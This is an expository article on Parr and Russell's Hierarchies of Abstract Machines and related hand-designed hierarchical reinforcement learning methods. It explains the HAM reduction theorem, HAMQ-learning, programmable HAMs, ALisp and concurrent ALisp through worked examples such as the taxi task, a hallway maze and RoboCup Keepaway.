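# Hierarchies of Abstract Machines and hand-designed hierarchical reinforcement learning: what fixed program structure buys and costs

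## Reinforcement learning, state machines and partly written controllers

A Hierarchy of Abstract Machines, or HAM, is a partly written controller for a robot or software agent. A programmer writes it as a set of state machines that call one another, and leaves some of the decisions for the agent to learn. Parr and Russell (1997) presented it in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* as a way to give a learner some of its programmer's knowledge. It draws on both reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to behave by trial and error, and ordinary programming, where a person breaks a job into routines and writes each one.

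### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual model of its surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

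The taxi task, a standard small example, comes from Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (1999). A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid with some walls and four marked squares called Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. Each episode starts with the taxi on a random square, a passenger at one of the marked squares, and a destination that is also one of the four. The taxi has six actions: move North, South, East or West, Pickup, and Putdown. Every action earns a reward of −1, and a successful delivery earns a further +20 and ends the episode. An illegal Pickup or Putdown earns −10. Driving into a wall earns the usual −1 and leaves the taxi where it was. The passenger can be at any of the four marked squares or in the taxi, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

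The agent aims to maximise total reward. In a task that ends, like the taxi's, the total can be a plain sum. In a task that runs forever, the sum may be infinite, so researchers multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so it needs no model of the world.

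Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action (3,000 entries for the taxi) and fills it with arbitrary numbers at the start. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimated value. The estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks so that the learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

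That guarantee does not cover the speed of learning. Suppose the taxi's table starts at zero, α is 1/2, there is no discounting, and the taxi makes its first successful delivery by chance. The entry for Putdown at the destination rises to 9.5, half of the 19 points that the action earned. But the entry for the move that brought the taxi onto that square has already dropped to −0.5, because when the agent updated it, the table still held only zeros for the destination. That entry rises to 4 only when a later episode brings the taxi through the same state and it makes the same move again. The entry for the move before that needs yet another visit. Knowledge of the reward moves back one step at a time, and Dietterich points out that the length of the path from start to goal therefore determines how long learning takes for any flat learner, one that chooses a primitive action at every step with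 no hierarchy imposed.

### Decisions that last several steps

If "drive to the passenger" counted as a single decision, one update could carry the news back across the whole drive. An MDP has no place for such a decision, since each of its actions takes exactly one time step. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) makes room for it. A decision may take several steps, possibly a random number of them, and the agent discounts the value of the next decision by that many steps. Q-learning needs only a small change:

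Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

Here o is the decision, k is the number of steps it lasted, s′ is the state in which it ended, and r is the total reward collected during those steps, discounted back to the start of the decision. If γ is 0.9 and the drive takes eight moves, the agent multiplies the value of what comes next by 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Without discounting, γ is 1, so the length of the drive matters only through the reward of −1 for each move.

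The best-known way to build such decisions is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined by three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

An option to open a door, for instance, is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option terminates when the door is open. The initiation set lets a programmer who writes a docking routine for a mobile robot restrict it to states where the charger is in sight, so the programmer need not specify what the robot should do anywhere else. An ordinary action also counts as an option that always stops after one step. Sutton and colleagues prove that an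 MDP with any fixed set of options is an SMDP if the agent chooses only among those options and runs each to its end. Existing SMDP methods and their convergence results therefore apply directly.

Their own illustration is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move goes in the wrong direction one time in three. They wrote eight options, two per room, each taking the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two hallways. Then they computed values for a goal in a hallway by sweeping repeatedly over all the cells. With single moves, accurate values spread outward by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most of the grid still had its starting value of zero. With the hallway options, two sweeps were enough for a complete and optimal policy. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could not fully solve this task because they all end in hallways,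 so the agent also needed single moves.

### State machines and subroutine calls

The programming half of the subject uses two devices, neither of which involves learning. The first is the finite state machine, a controller that is always in one of a fixed, finite number of internal states, each with a rule for what to do and which state to enter next. These internal states are easy to confuse with states of the world because the literature calls both "states".

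Rodney Brooks built robots out of state machines. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) prints the code for a four-state machine that steers around obstacles. In the first state, the machine waits until it has both a desired heading and a reading of the surroundings, in which each obstacle the sonar detects counts as a repelling force. In the second, it combines the two into one direction. In the third, it checks whether the resulting force is large enough to matter, and returns to the first state if it isn't. Otherwise it moves to the fourth, sends the robot a command, and returns to the first. A person can trace every path through this machine on paper, and the robot learns nothing from running it.

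The other device is the subroutine call. One routine calls another, which runs to its end and then returns control. The computer tracks these calls on a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the top. In Dietterich's version of the taxi task, a routine called Root calls Get to fetch the passenger and then Put to deliver them. Both use a third routine, Navigate, which takes a marked square as its parameter. If the passenger is waiting at Red, the stack holds Root, Get and Navigate(Red), from bottom to top, and Navigate(Red) picks a move such as North. After the taxi makes each move, the computer removes from the top of the stack any routine that has reached its goal. When the taxi arrives at Red, the computer removes Navigate(Red), and Get, now on top, issues the Pickup.

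The taxi's next move now depends on the stack as well as on the world. With the taxi on the same square and the same passenger waiting, Navigate(Red) and Navigate(Blue) may require opposite moves. The behaviour is therefore no longer a policy that assigns one action to each state of the environment. To recover a Markov model, the state must include the stack's contents, and HAMs depend on a step of this kind.

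### Between a written controller and a learned one

Parr and Russell describe their language as covering everything from no constraint to a fully specified solution. The taxi task illustrates both extremes. A programmer with a map of the grid can specify every turn, which produces a program that works immediately but goes wrong if someone moves a wall. With no constraint, a flat Q-learner starts with its 3,000 arbitrary values and has to learn from repeated penalties of −10 not to put a passenger down in the wrong place.

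A partial program sits between the two. The code library *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, which implements work from Russell's group at Berkeley, describes it as a regular program with some choices left unspecified. A completion is a rule that settles all of those choices, and the learner has to find the best one. For the taxi, the programmer might specify that the agent fetches first and delivers second, and that it attempts Pickup only at the passenger's square and Putdown only at the destination, but leave every choice of direction open. An agent running this program never makes an illegal Pickup or Putdown, so it doesn't have to learn to avoid them. It also cannot depart from the written order, which does no harm here because that order is the right one. Andre and Russell (2000) write in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a later work on the same approach, that the programmer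 need only partly describe a behaviour and "reinforcement learning does the rest".

Hierarchical methods differ in what the programmer leaves for the agent to learn. With options in their simplest form, the programmer writes a complete policy for each piece of behaviour, and the agent learns only when to use each one. In a HAM, the programmer can leave choices for the agent to learn anywhere inside the machines. In MAXQ, Dietterich's own method, the programmer specifies when each subtask is finished and how good each way of finishing is, and the agent learns how to complete the subtask.

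The case for any of these is that people often know a good deal about a task before learning starts. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare hierarchy to high-level programming languages in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a broad survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning. Assembly code can be made to run faster, but most large software projects would be infeasible to write in it. The researchers also warn that a hierarchy that fits the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour.

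Most of the ingredients of HAMs existed before 1997. Brooks arranged state machines in layers, with obstacle avoidance at the bottom and wandering and exploring above it. A higher layer could override a lower one while the lower one kept running. Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, wrote controllers as ordered lists of rules in which the first rule whose condition holds decides the action, and the action may itself be another such list. These programs keep checking the conditions at every level, so a higher list can redirect the agent at any moment, whereas in an ordinary subroutine call the caller waits for control to return. In both designs, a person wrote the whole controller.

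Hierarchical task network planning supplied the idea of a library of decompositions. *UMCP* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) formalises this kind of planner, which starts from a compound task, such as building a house, and replaces it with smaller tasks according to stored methods until only directly executable actions remain. Parr and Russell credit such planners with solutions tens of thousands of steps long, compared with tens of steps for flat planners.

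The idea of leaving a program partly unwritten on purpose came from work in logic. Hsu (1991), in *Synthesizing efficient agents from partial programs*, used such programs to specify an agent's behaviour incrementally. Running an arbitrary one required proving theorems, which can be computationally intractable, so Hsu gave an algorithm that compiles a restricted class of partial programs into finite agents that choose each action within a bounded time. Parr and Russell kept the partial program but let the agent learn from reward how to make the choices the program left open. The agent's actions can have uncertain results, and it need not know their probabilities beforehand.

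## How a hierarchy of abstract machines constrains a learner

Parr and Russell's partial programs are finite state machines in which some states leave the next step open. One of their simplest examples is a machine that repeatedly chooses between moving right and moving down. An agent running it on a grid still has to learn where to turn, but it will never go up or left, so the learner need not consider any policy that does. Larger machines narrow the search in the same way. Because machines can also call one another, a programmer can constrain some parts of a behaviour tightly and others loosely.

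### What a machine consists of

Each machine has a finite set of machine states, a rule for where to start and a rule for what comes next. Every machine state belongs to one of four types:

- An action state executes one primitive action in the environment, such as a move north.
- A call state starts another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state lists several next machine states and leaves the selection to learning.
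- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to the call state that started it.

After an action, or after a called machine returns, a transition function selects the next machine state. The choice may be random, and it depends on the current machine state and some features of the resulting environment state, such as whether there is a wall ahead. The start function also depends on the environment state, so a machine can begin in different states in different surroundings. A HAM consists of an initial machine and every machine it can reach through calls.

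Parr's dissertation *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (1998), which sets out the theory in full, adds the conditions that the initial machine never stops and that no machine loops forever without executing an action. Such a loop would arise if a machine kept calling another that stopped at once.

Choice states are most useful where the programmer doesn't know what the agent should do. In one of Parr's examples, a robot enters a room at the bottom and has to leave by a door in the right-hand wall. It has a sonar on each of its four sides. The programmer writes two crude machines, one that moves right or up at random and one that moves right or down. Each stops when the robot passes through the door or reaches the right-hand wall. If the upper sonar detects a wall, the robot has gone too high and the right-and-down machine should run next; if the lower sonar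 detects one, the right-and-up machine should. But if only the right-hand sonar detects a wall, the robot has missed the door and the readings don't show whether it is above or below, so Parr puts a choice state there. The resulting machine works in a room of any size, and the agent has to learn only what to do at a few squares along one wall.

A HAM can consist of a single choice state that repeatedly offers every primitive action. Parr calls this the null HAM, and an agent that runs it is an ordinary flat learner. HAMs can also represent options. A programmer can write an option's policy as a machine, express its termination condition as transitions to a stop state, and call that machine from a choice state that may also offer primitive actions.

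### A program for navigating hallways

Parr and Russell's main example is a maze of hallways with about 3,600 states. Parts of the hallways are blocked by obstacles several squares across. A robot starts in the top left corner and can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot slips sideways. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5, and the discount factor is 0.999.

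The program has three levels. The top machine is little more than a choice state that selects one of the four compass directions and calls the hallway machine for that direction. A hallway machine keeps the robot moving in its direction until the hallway ends or meets another, and then returns control to the top machine. If the robot runs into an obstacle, the hallway machine enters a choice state with four strategies for getting past it. Two back away from the obstacle and two try to follow its wall. The machines at the bottom level carry out these strategies with single moves.

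The machines use two sonars instead of a map. A short-range sonar, aimed low, detects obstacles in the four adjacent squares. A long-range sonar, aimed high, detects larger features such as intersections and the ends of hallways. The readings also rule out pointless choices. In the starting corner, for example, the long-range sonar detects a wall to the north, so the top machine doesn't offer north as a direction.

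Suppose the agent chooses east. The eastward hallway machine moves the robot along until the short-range sonar detects an obstacle ahead. The agent then chooses between following the wall and backing off. If it follows the wall, a simple machine tries to take the robot round the edge, which works on many obstacles but fails on those that are hollow on the side facing the robot. Backing off gets the robot round any obstacle in this maze, but can waste time on those that don't require it. Parr and Russell could have written a rule for picking between the strategies, but a good rule would depend on the shapes of the obstacles, so they left the choice to the agent.

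| Level | What the programmer decides | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The robot picks a direction only at the start, at corners and at intersections | Which direction to take at each of these places |
| Hallway | The robot continues in that direction until the hallway ends or meets another | Which strategy to use at each obstacle |
| Obstacle | The moves that make up each strategy | Nothing |

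The program contains no information about where the goal is or how the hallways connect. Parr points out that the same machines would work in any maze where the robot had similar sensors. The machines also forbid many behaviors, such as turning around halfway down a clear hallway, even if that would be the quickest way to the goal.

### Combining the program with the environment

Parr and Russell combine the program H (the HAM) and its environment M (the MDP) into a single decision process, H∘M, to find the best way to make the open choices. A state of H∘M is a pair [s, m] of an environment state s and a machine state m. The machine state is needed, like the stack in the taxi task, because the robot's next move depends on the program as well as on the robot's position.

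What can happen from a pair [s, m] depends on the type of m:

- If m is an action state, the environment moves to a new state t with the probability that M gives, and the machine moves to a new state n with the probability that its transition function gives for m and t. The probability of reaching [t, n] is the product of the two.
- If m is a call state, the environment stays as it is, and the machine component becomes the start state of the called machine.
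- If m is a choice state, the environment again stays as it is, and the agent selects one of the listed machine states.
- If m is a stop state, control returns to the call state that started this machine, and the caller's transition function picks what comes next.

The agent receives rewards only when it executes an action in the environment. Calls, choices and stops take no time, so they add no discounting.

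Taken literally, this produces a huge process. A program with 100 machine states in a maze with 3,600 environment states would have 360,000 pairs. But many of these can never occur, such as a robot following the wall of an obstacle in an empty stretch of hallway. Parr's procedure searches outward from the initial pair and lists only the pairs the agent can reach.

The second saving is larger. At most of the remaining pairs, the machine is in an action, call or stop state, so the agent has nothing to decide, although the outcome may still be random. The procedure can therefore remove these pairs and connect the choice points directly.

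Andre and Russell illustrate both savings with a machine that has three action states and one choice state, in an environment with four states. There are therefore 16 pairs of machine state and environment state. The machine reaches its choice state only after an action that always leads to environment state 1 or 4, so the agent never has to choose in environment states 2 and 3. The reduced process has only the two remaining choice points as its states.

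Parr shows with a different example that removing a state need not lose any information. A robot's motor works with some probability on each time step, and if it fails, the robot tries again on the next step. One model adds a waiting state, in which the robot has no decision to make. Another omits this state, treats the move as always succeeding, and discounts the value of the next square more heavily. If the motor works with probability 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.9, the second model needs a discount factor of about 0.878, which is the expected value of 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of steps the move takes. Both models give the same value to every decision.

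The same idea works for any pair x at which the agent has no choice. The new probability of going from one pair to another is the old direct probability plus the probability of getting there through x. The new, longer transition includes the rewards and discounting from x. For speed, Parr's implementation removes whole groups of connected pairs at once by solving a system of linear equations for each group. The result is an SMDP because the time between choice points can vary.

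### The reduction theorem

Parr and Russell call the reduced process reduce(H∘M), and its states are the choice points of H∘M. Their central theorem is that, for any MDP M and any HAM H, the optimal policy for reduce(H∘M) corresponds to the best policy for M among those consistent with H. A policy is consistent with H if an agent could produce it by running H and choosing an option at each choice state.

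The proof first shows that H∘M has the Markov property. In an action state, the environment changes according to M, and the machine's next state depends only on its current state and the resulting environment state. In the other three types of machine state, the environment doesn't change, and the program determines what the machine can do.

A policy for H∘M is a completion of H, because the only decisions in H∘M are those at choice states. All rewards and discounting in H∘M come from M, so the value of a policy in H∘M equals the reward an agent can expect from running the completed program in the original environment. The best policy for H∘M is therefore the best completion of H. Removing the pairs where only one thing can happen takes away no decisions and leaves the values at choice states unchanged.

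The 1997 paper omits the proofs of the first two steps, but Parr's dissertation includes them. The paper calls H∘M an MDP, while the dissertation treats it as an SMDP from the outset because moves inside the program take no time and actions in the environment take one step.

The theorem makes the reduction exact, so a value computed in reduce(H∘M) is the true expected value of running that program in M. Other ways of shrinking an MDP, such as treating similar states as one, usually solve an approximate problem, and their values may differ from the reward the agent would actually receive. The theorem covers only the policies that the program permits, and the best of those may be much worse than the best policy overall.

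The reduced process isn't always smaller than the original MDP. The null HAM has one choice point for every environment state, so its reduced process is no smaller. A program with several choice states that the agent could reach on every square would have more choice points than the maze has states. The reduction comes from long stretches of behaviour in which the program determines what the agent does.

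### What a choice may depend on

A machine's transitions use only a few features of the environment, but a learned choice can depend on all of it. The hallway machine tests whether there is an obstacle ahead, and enters the same choice state at every obstacle in the maze. Each choice point pairs this machine state with the complete environment state, which in the maze includes the robot's exact square. The agent can therefore learn to back off from a hollow obstacle in one hallway and follow the wall round a flat one in another, although the program does not test for the difference. If the agent had to make the same choice at every obstacle, it could only learn which strategy works best on average.

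This division lets the programmer write in general terms. The instruction to try something at each obstacle applies in any maze, and the agent works out the details for the maze it is in. In a new maze the machines would still apply, but the agent would have to learn its choices again because the learned values are tied to squares of the old maze.

The agent needs more information than the program does. Parr and Russell assume that the agent always has a complete description of the environment state. A robot with only its two sonars could run every machine in the navigation program, but it might not be able to tell one obstacle from another when it had to choose. Parr and Russell note that HAMs still apply directly to an agent with incomplete information if it can always tell environment states apart at its choice points. They left the more general case to later research.

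### Why the calls had to form a tree

The 1997 definition requires the call graph, which links each machine to the machines it calls, to be a tree, with only one path from the initial machine to any other. Two machines therefore can't share a subroutine, and no machine can call itself, directly or through others.

The restriction to a tree comes from the stop states. Suppose the northward and eastward hallway machines could both call the same wall-following machine. When that machine stops, control has to return to whichever one called it, but the pair [s, m] records only the robot's surroundings and that the wall-following machine has stopped. The same pair could lead to northward or eastward travel, depending on a call made many steps earlier, so H∘M would no longer be Markov. In a tree, each machine has only one possible caller, so the machine state determines the entire call stack.

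A programmer who wants to share a subroutine can get around this by copying it for each caller and renaming the copied states. This works unless a machine ends up calling itself, which would require infinitely many copies. But copying makes the program larger. In the navigation program, one top-level machine, four hallway machines and four obstacle strategies under each hallway machine would come to 21 machines, and Andre and Russell report that the full program had 37. The agent also learns separately in each copy, so what it learns about an obstacle while travelling north goes into different entries from what it learns about the same obstacle while travelling east.

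Bai and Russell (2017) remove the restriction in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions*. They replace the machine state in each pair with the whole stack, which records the active machines, their current states, their parameters and the values of their local variables. A choice point is then an environment state together with a stack that has a choice state at the top. Because the stack records which machine made each call, a machine that reaches a stop state can always return to its caller, and the machines can call one another in any arrangement. A program whose machines call themselves can have infinitely many possible stacks, but the original theorems concern programs with finitely many.

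### Learning at the choice points

Constructing reduce(H∘M) requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. Parr and Russell therefore devised HAMQ-learning, a version of Q-learning that learns at the program's choice points. The agent runs the program in the environment without ever constructing H∘M.

Its table has an entry Q([s, m], c) for each choice point [s, m] and each choice c available there. Between choice points, the agent remembers the last choice point, the choice it made there, and two running totals. One is the accumulated reward R, which starts at 0, and the other is the accumulated discount D, which starts at 1. Each time an action in the environment earns a reward r, the agent updates both, in this order:

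R ← R + D r

D ← D γ

When the program arrives at the next choice point [s′, m′], the agent changes one entry of the table:

Q([s, m], c) ← (1 − α) Q([s, m], c) + α [ R + D max Q([s′, m′], c′) ]

As before, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The maximum is over all choices c′ available at the new choice point. The part in square brackets is the target, an estimate of the choice's value based on what just happened. After the update, the agent resets R to 0 and D to 1, and makes its next choice.

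Suppose a robot meets an obstacle, chooses to back off, and makes three moves before the program reaches another choice state. For simplicity, let each move give a reward of −1 and let γ be 0.9, unlike in Parr and Russell's maze.

| After move | Accumulated reward R | Accumulated discount D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | −2.71 | 0.729 |

If the best choice at the new choice point has a value of 10, it contributes 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, so the target is −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58. With an old value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for backing off at this obstacle rises to 2.29. If the same thing happened again and that best choice still had a value of 10, the entry would move half of the remaining distance to the target and reach 3.435.

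A flat Q-learner would have updated three entries during the same three moves, one for each square the robot left. The HAMQ-learner updates one entry, using the value of the choice point it reaches after the detour. It stores nothing about the squares in between, where it had no decision to make.

Sometimes the program goes from one choice point to another without any action in between. In Bai and Russell's program for the taxi task, Root chooses between Get and Put. If the agent chooses Get while the taxi is away from the passenger, Get calls Navigate, which immediately has to choose a direction. The taxi hasn't moved, so R is still 0 and D is still 1. The value of choosing Get must therefore equal the value of the best choice that Navigate now has. (Andre and Russell give the discount for a step taken only inside the program as 0, but that looks like a slip, since it would erase the value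 of everything that followed.)

Ordinary HAMQ-learning has to learn this equality through repeated updates, as though the outcome were uncertain. Bai and Russell's algorithm, HAMQ-INT, records the transition the first time it occurs. From then on, it calculates the value of choosing Get by looking up the choices that follow. It stores each record with the results of the tests the machines made during the transition, such as whether the taxi had reached its target. One record therefore covers every environment state in which those tests have the same results.

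### What the convergence theorem guarantees

HAMQ-learning has a convergence guarantee similar to Q-learning's. For any finite-state MDP and any HAM, it converges with probability 1 to the optimal choice at every choice point of reduce(H∘M). This requires the same learning-rate conditions as Q-learning, and the agent must keep trying every choice at every choice point.

The proof relies on the reduction theorem. The average target in a HAMQ update is the same as if the agent were acting in reduce(H∘M) itself, so HAMQ-learning amounts to Q-learning in an SMDP. No proof that Q-learning converges in SMDPs seemed to have been published at the time, so Parr wrote one. Its main step shows that, on average, the update shrinks the largest error in the table by at least a fixed proportion, because discounting reduces the effect of any error in the value of the next choice point. Transitions that take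 no time aren't discounted, but Parr notes that the result extends to them if every cycle the agent can follow includes some discounting.

Parr points out that a Q-learning agent must keep making apparently bad choices forever to be sure of finding the best policy, though in practice it makes them less and less often. In the maze experiments, the agent selected each choice with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the estimated value of the choice and T is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature, all choices are almost equally likely. As the temperature falls, the agent settles on the choice with the highest Q. The agent can explore only at choice states, so its exploration stays within the program. In the maze, this kept the robot moving down whole hallways from the start, and it learned much faster than a flat learner.

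The theorem guarantees the best completion of the program, but an agent that has found it can stop following the program. The same environment state may belong to several pairs of environment and machine states with different values, because the robot could be there in the middle of different routines. In each environment state, the agent can instead find the machine state with the highest value and act as the program would from there. This gives an ordinary policy with one action for each environment state, and Parr proves that its value from every state is at least that of the best pair containing that state. To make this switch, the agent needs values for all the pairs, including those without a choice. HAMQ-learning doesn't store all of these, so Parr suggests estimating them with a second learning process that runs alongside it.

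## What the fixed structure saves the programmer and the learner

Parr and Russell tested their navigation program first with a planner that was given the maze's transition probabilities and then with a learner that wasn't. The planner used policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and switching to any action with a higher value. It took 4,544 seconds to find the optimal policy on the original model, which had about 3,600 states, and 185 seconds on the reduced model, whose only states are the program's choice points.

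That is nearly 25 times faster, but building the reduced model took another 866 seconds, with code that Parr and Russell describe as underoptimized. The total of 1,051 seconds is still less than a quarter of the original time. However, policy iteration on the reduced model finds only the best policy that the program allows, whereas on the original maze it finds the best policy overall.

The learning experiment, averaged over ten runs, gave a larger gap. The HAMQ-learner needed 270,000 steps to reach a level of performance that took a flat Q-learner 9,000,000. Even after 20,000,000 steps, the flat learner still performed worse than the HAMQ-learner. With unlimited time it would do at least as well, since Q-learning converges to the best policy overall. Parr and Russell acknowledge that eligibility traces, which spread the credit for a reward over many recent decisions, would have helped the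 flat learner, but the same technique works with HAMs. They also remark that the speedup reflects the knowledge in the program, whose 37 hand-written machines supplied what the flat learner had to discover from scratch.

### Shorter programs for the same learner

Writing those machines was laborious, and Andre and Russell set out to make it easier. Their test case, the Deliver-Patrol task, has 38,400 states. A robot moves through a building of similar five-by-five rooms, delivers mail, and patrols four places where extra rewards sometimes appear. It has to keep its battery charged and its camera lens clean. It can move slowly, or move fast and risk hitting the furniture.

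In the original HAM language, the programmer needs one machine for crossing a room from north to south, another for crossing it from east to west, and so on. The lens is worse. The robot should clean it whenever it gets dirty, so the programmer has to insert a check after every state of every machine. Programmable HAMs, or PHAMs, avoid this repetition with four features that most programming languages have in some form:

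- Parameters let one routine cover many cases. A single room-crossing routine takes the door and the speed as inputs.
- Interrupts suspend a routine, deal with an event, and then resume the routine. The robot stops to clean its lens and carries on.
- Aborts work in the same way but without the resumption. If the battery runs low, the robot gives up its current activity.
- Memory variables store information for later. The delivery routine uses one to pass a stored location to the navigation routine.

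With these features, the Deliver-Patrol program needs 9 machines, while an equivalent plain HAM needs 63. For a maze like Parr and Russell's, a PHAM needs 7 machines and a plain HAM needs 37.

| Deliver-Patrol | Flat learner | Plain HAM | Programmable HAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines to write | None | 63 | 9 |
| Situations that need a decision | 38,400 | 7,816 | 7,816 |
| Values to learn | 307,200 | 15,800 | 15,800 |

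The last two columns differ only in the first row. A programmer can translate any PHAM into a plain HAM by making copies for every combination of parameter values, memory contents and interrupt conditions. The two programs then have the same choice points and learn equally fast. Parameters, memory and interrupts therefore save the programmer time but don't by themselves speed up learning.

The learner's saving comes from having a program at all. The agent must make a decision in about a fifth as many situations as the flat learner, and it has about two options on average instead of eight. Together these reductions cut the number of values to learn by a factor of nearly 20. Averaged over 25 runs, Q-learning with the program was far faster than flat Q-learning.

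The programmer decides how much to leave open. The main Deliver-Patrol program let the robot learn its routes and the order of its patrol, and this left it free to learn to linger in the mail room. Andre and Russell also tested a more detailed program that left only the speed of travel open.

### A taxi program in ALisp

Andre and Russell later moved the approach into Lisp, an established programming language, which gave programmers recursion and complex data structures. In the resulting language, ALisp, a partial program is ordinary code with a few extra commands. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, use it to program a taxi with several passengers waiting, some more generous than others. The version below simplifies their syntax and merges some of their routines:

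```lisp
(defun work-shift ()
  (loop until (shift-over)
        do (call serve-one)))

(defun serve-one ()
  (let ((p (choose (people-waiting))))      ; OPEN: which passenger?
    (call drive-to (pickup-point p))
    (action pickup)
    (call drive-to (drop-point p))
    (action dropoff)))

(defun drive-to (place)
  (loop until (equal place (taxi-square))
        do (action (choose '(N S E W)))))   ; OPEN: which direction?
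```

The program fixes the order of steps in a trip but leaves open which direction to drive and which passenger to pick up. Choosing a direction is the familiar problem of finding a short route. Choosing a passenger is harder to write a rule for, because the best choice depends on the fare, how long the trip will take, and how well placed the taxi will be afterwards. Even on a six-by-six grid with two passengers, this world has 15,552 states.

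A programmer can convert a HAM diagram into code like this by turning each machine into a function. Bai and Russell recommend doing so because code is much quicker to design and run.

### Several threads choosing together

ALisp runs one routine at a time. That doesn't suit Stratagus, an open-source strategy game in which one peasant may be carrying gold while another builds and a group of footmen attacks. A single ALisp program would have to keep track of every unfinished activity. Separate programs for each unit wouldn't capture the connections between their decisions, such as whether to spend the available gold on a peasant or a footman.

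*Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) introduced concurrent ALisp, in which a partial program can run several threads at once, each with its own call stack. A workshop paper by Marthi, Russell and Latham, in the proceedings *Reasoning, Representation, and Learning in Computer Games* (edited by Aha, Muñoz-Avila and van Lent, 2005), gives an example in which the agent starts with one peasant and has to defeat an ogre as quickly as possible. It must gather gold, build a barracks and train footmen, who are each much weaker than the ogre but do more damage when they attack as a group.

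The program has one thread that sends idle peasants to mine or build, one that allocates the gold, two that train peasants and footmen, and one that decides when to attack. A thread can start others, so each attacking group gets its own thread. Roughly, the program runs until every thread has reached a choice or an action. The agent then makes all the pending choices together while the game is paused. Once the threads that control units and buildings have all reached actions, those actions happen simultaneously and the game advances by one step.

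Choosing jointly lets the agent compare combinations of decisions, but there may be far too many of them. Ten peasants with four directions each have 4¹⁰ joint choices, just over a million. A table of values is out of the question, so the agent approximates the value of a joint choice as a weighted sum:

Q(ω, u) ≈ w₁ f₁(ω, u) + w₂ f₂(ω, u) + … + wₙ fₙ(ω, u)

Here ω is the state of the game and the program together, and u is the joint choice. A programmer writes each feature f, and the agent learns the weights w. One feature measures the amount of gold. Another equals 1 if at least three footmen are waiting and the joint choice includes an attack, and 0 otherwise. A third measures a peasant's distance from its destination, and all peasants share its weight, so what the agent learns from one peasant applies to the rest.

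If each feature involves only a few threads, the agent can find the best combination of choices without checking every one. It works through the threads one at a time, finding the best choice for each given its neighbours' choices. The computation grows linearly with the number of threads, but exponentially with how tightly the features connect them.

At first the agent trained no extra peasants and sent each footman into battle alone. After about 15,000 steps, or roughly an hour of game time, it was training several peasants and attacking in groups, and it beat the ogre in about half the time. The experiment compares the agent with its own untrained behaviour, so it doesn't measure how a flat learner would have done. Marthi, Russell and Latham report that designing the features takes much more time than writing the partial program, and that the choice of features can strongly affect what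 the agent learns.

### Choices that take no time

Bai and Russell point out that people find deep programs easier to write than shallow ones. Deep programs often produce several choices in a row with no action between them. HAMQ-INT calculates the value of such a choice from the choices that follow it. It detects these internal transitions with a clock that advances only when the agent acts in the environment. If the clock hasn't moved between two choice points, the transition between them was internal. The algorithm follows consecutive internal transitions until it reaches choices that lead to real actions, and the agent has to learn values only for those choices.

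Keepaway, a task from the simulated football league RoboCup, has many such sequences. Three keepers try to keep the ball on a small field while two takers try to win it. The players' positions and speeds vary continuously, and each time step lasts a tenth of a second. The keepers' reward is the number of steps until a taker kicks the ball or the ball leaves the field.

Bai and Russell's program fixes part of what a keeper does. A keeper with the ball chooses between passing and holding. A keeper who doesn't have the ball but can reach it first always goes for it. Any other keeper chooses between staying put and moving, and if it moves, it chooses one of four directions and one of two speeds. The three keepers run copies of the program and make their choices jointly, as in concurrent ALisp.

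Considered alone, a keeper with the ball chooses whether to hold or pass. If it passes, it picks one of two teammates and then one of two speeds before it kicks. Ordinary HAMQ-learning keeps eight values for these choices: two for passing and holding, two for the teammates, and four for the speeds, since the value of a speed may depend on the teammate. HAMQ-INT learns five, the value of holding and the values of the four combinations of teammate and speed. It calculates the value of choosing a teammate as the higher of the values for the two speeds, and the value of passing as the higher of the values for the two teammates. The saving multiplies when three keepers choose jointly.

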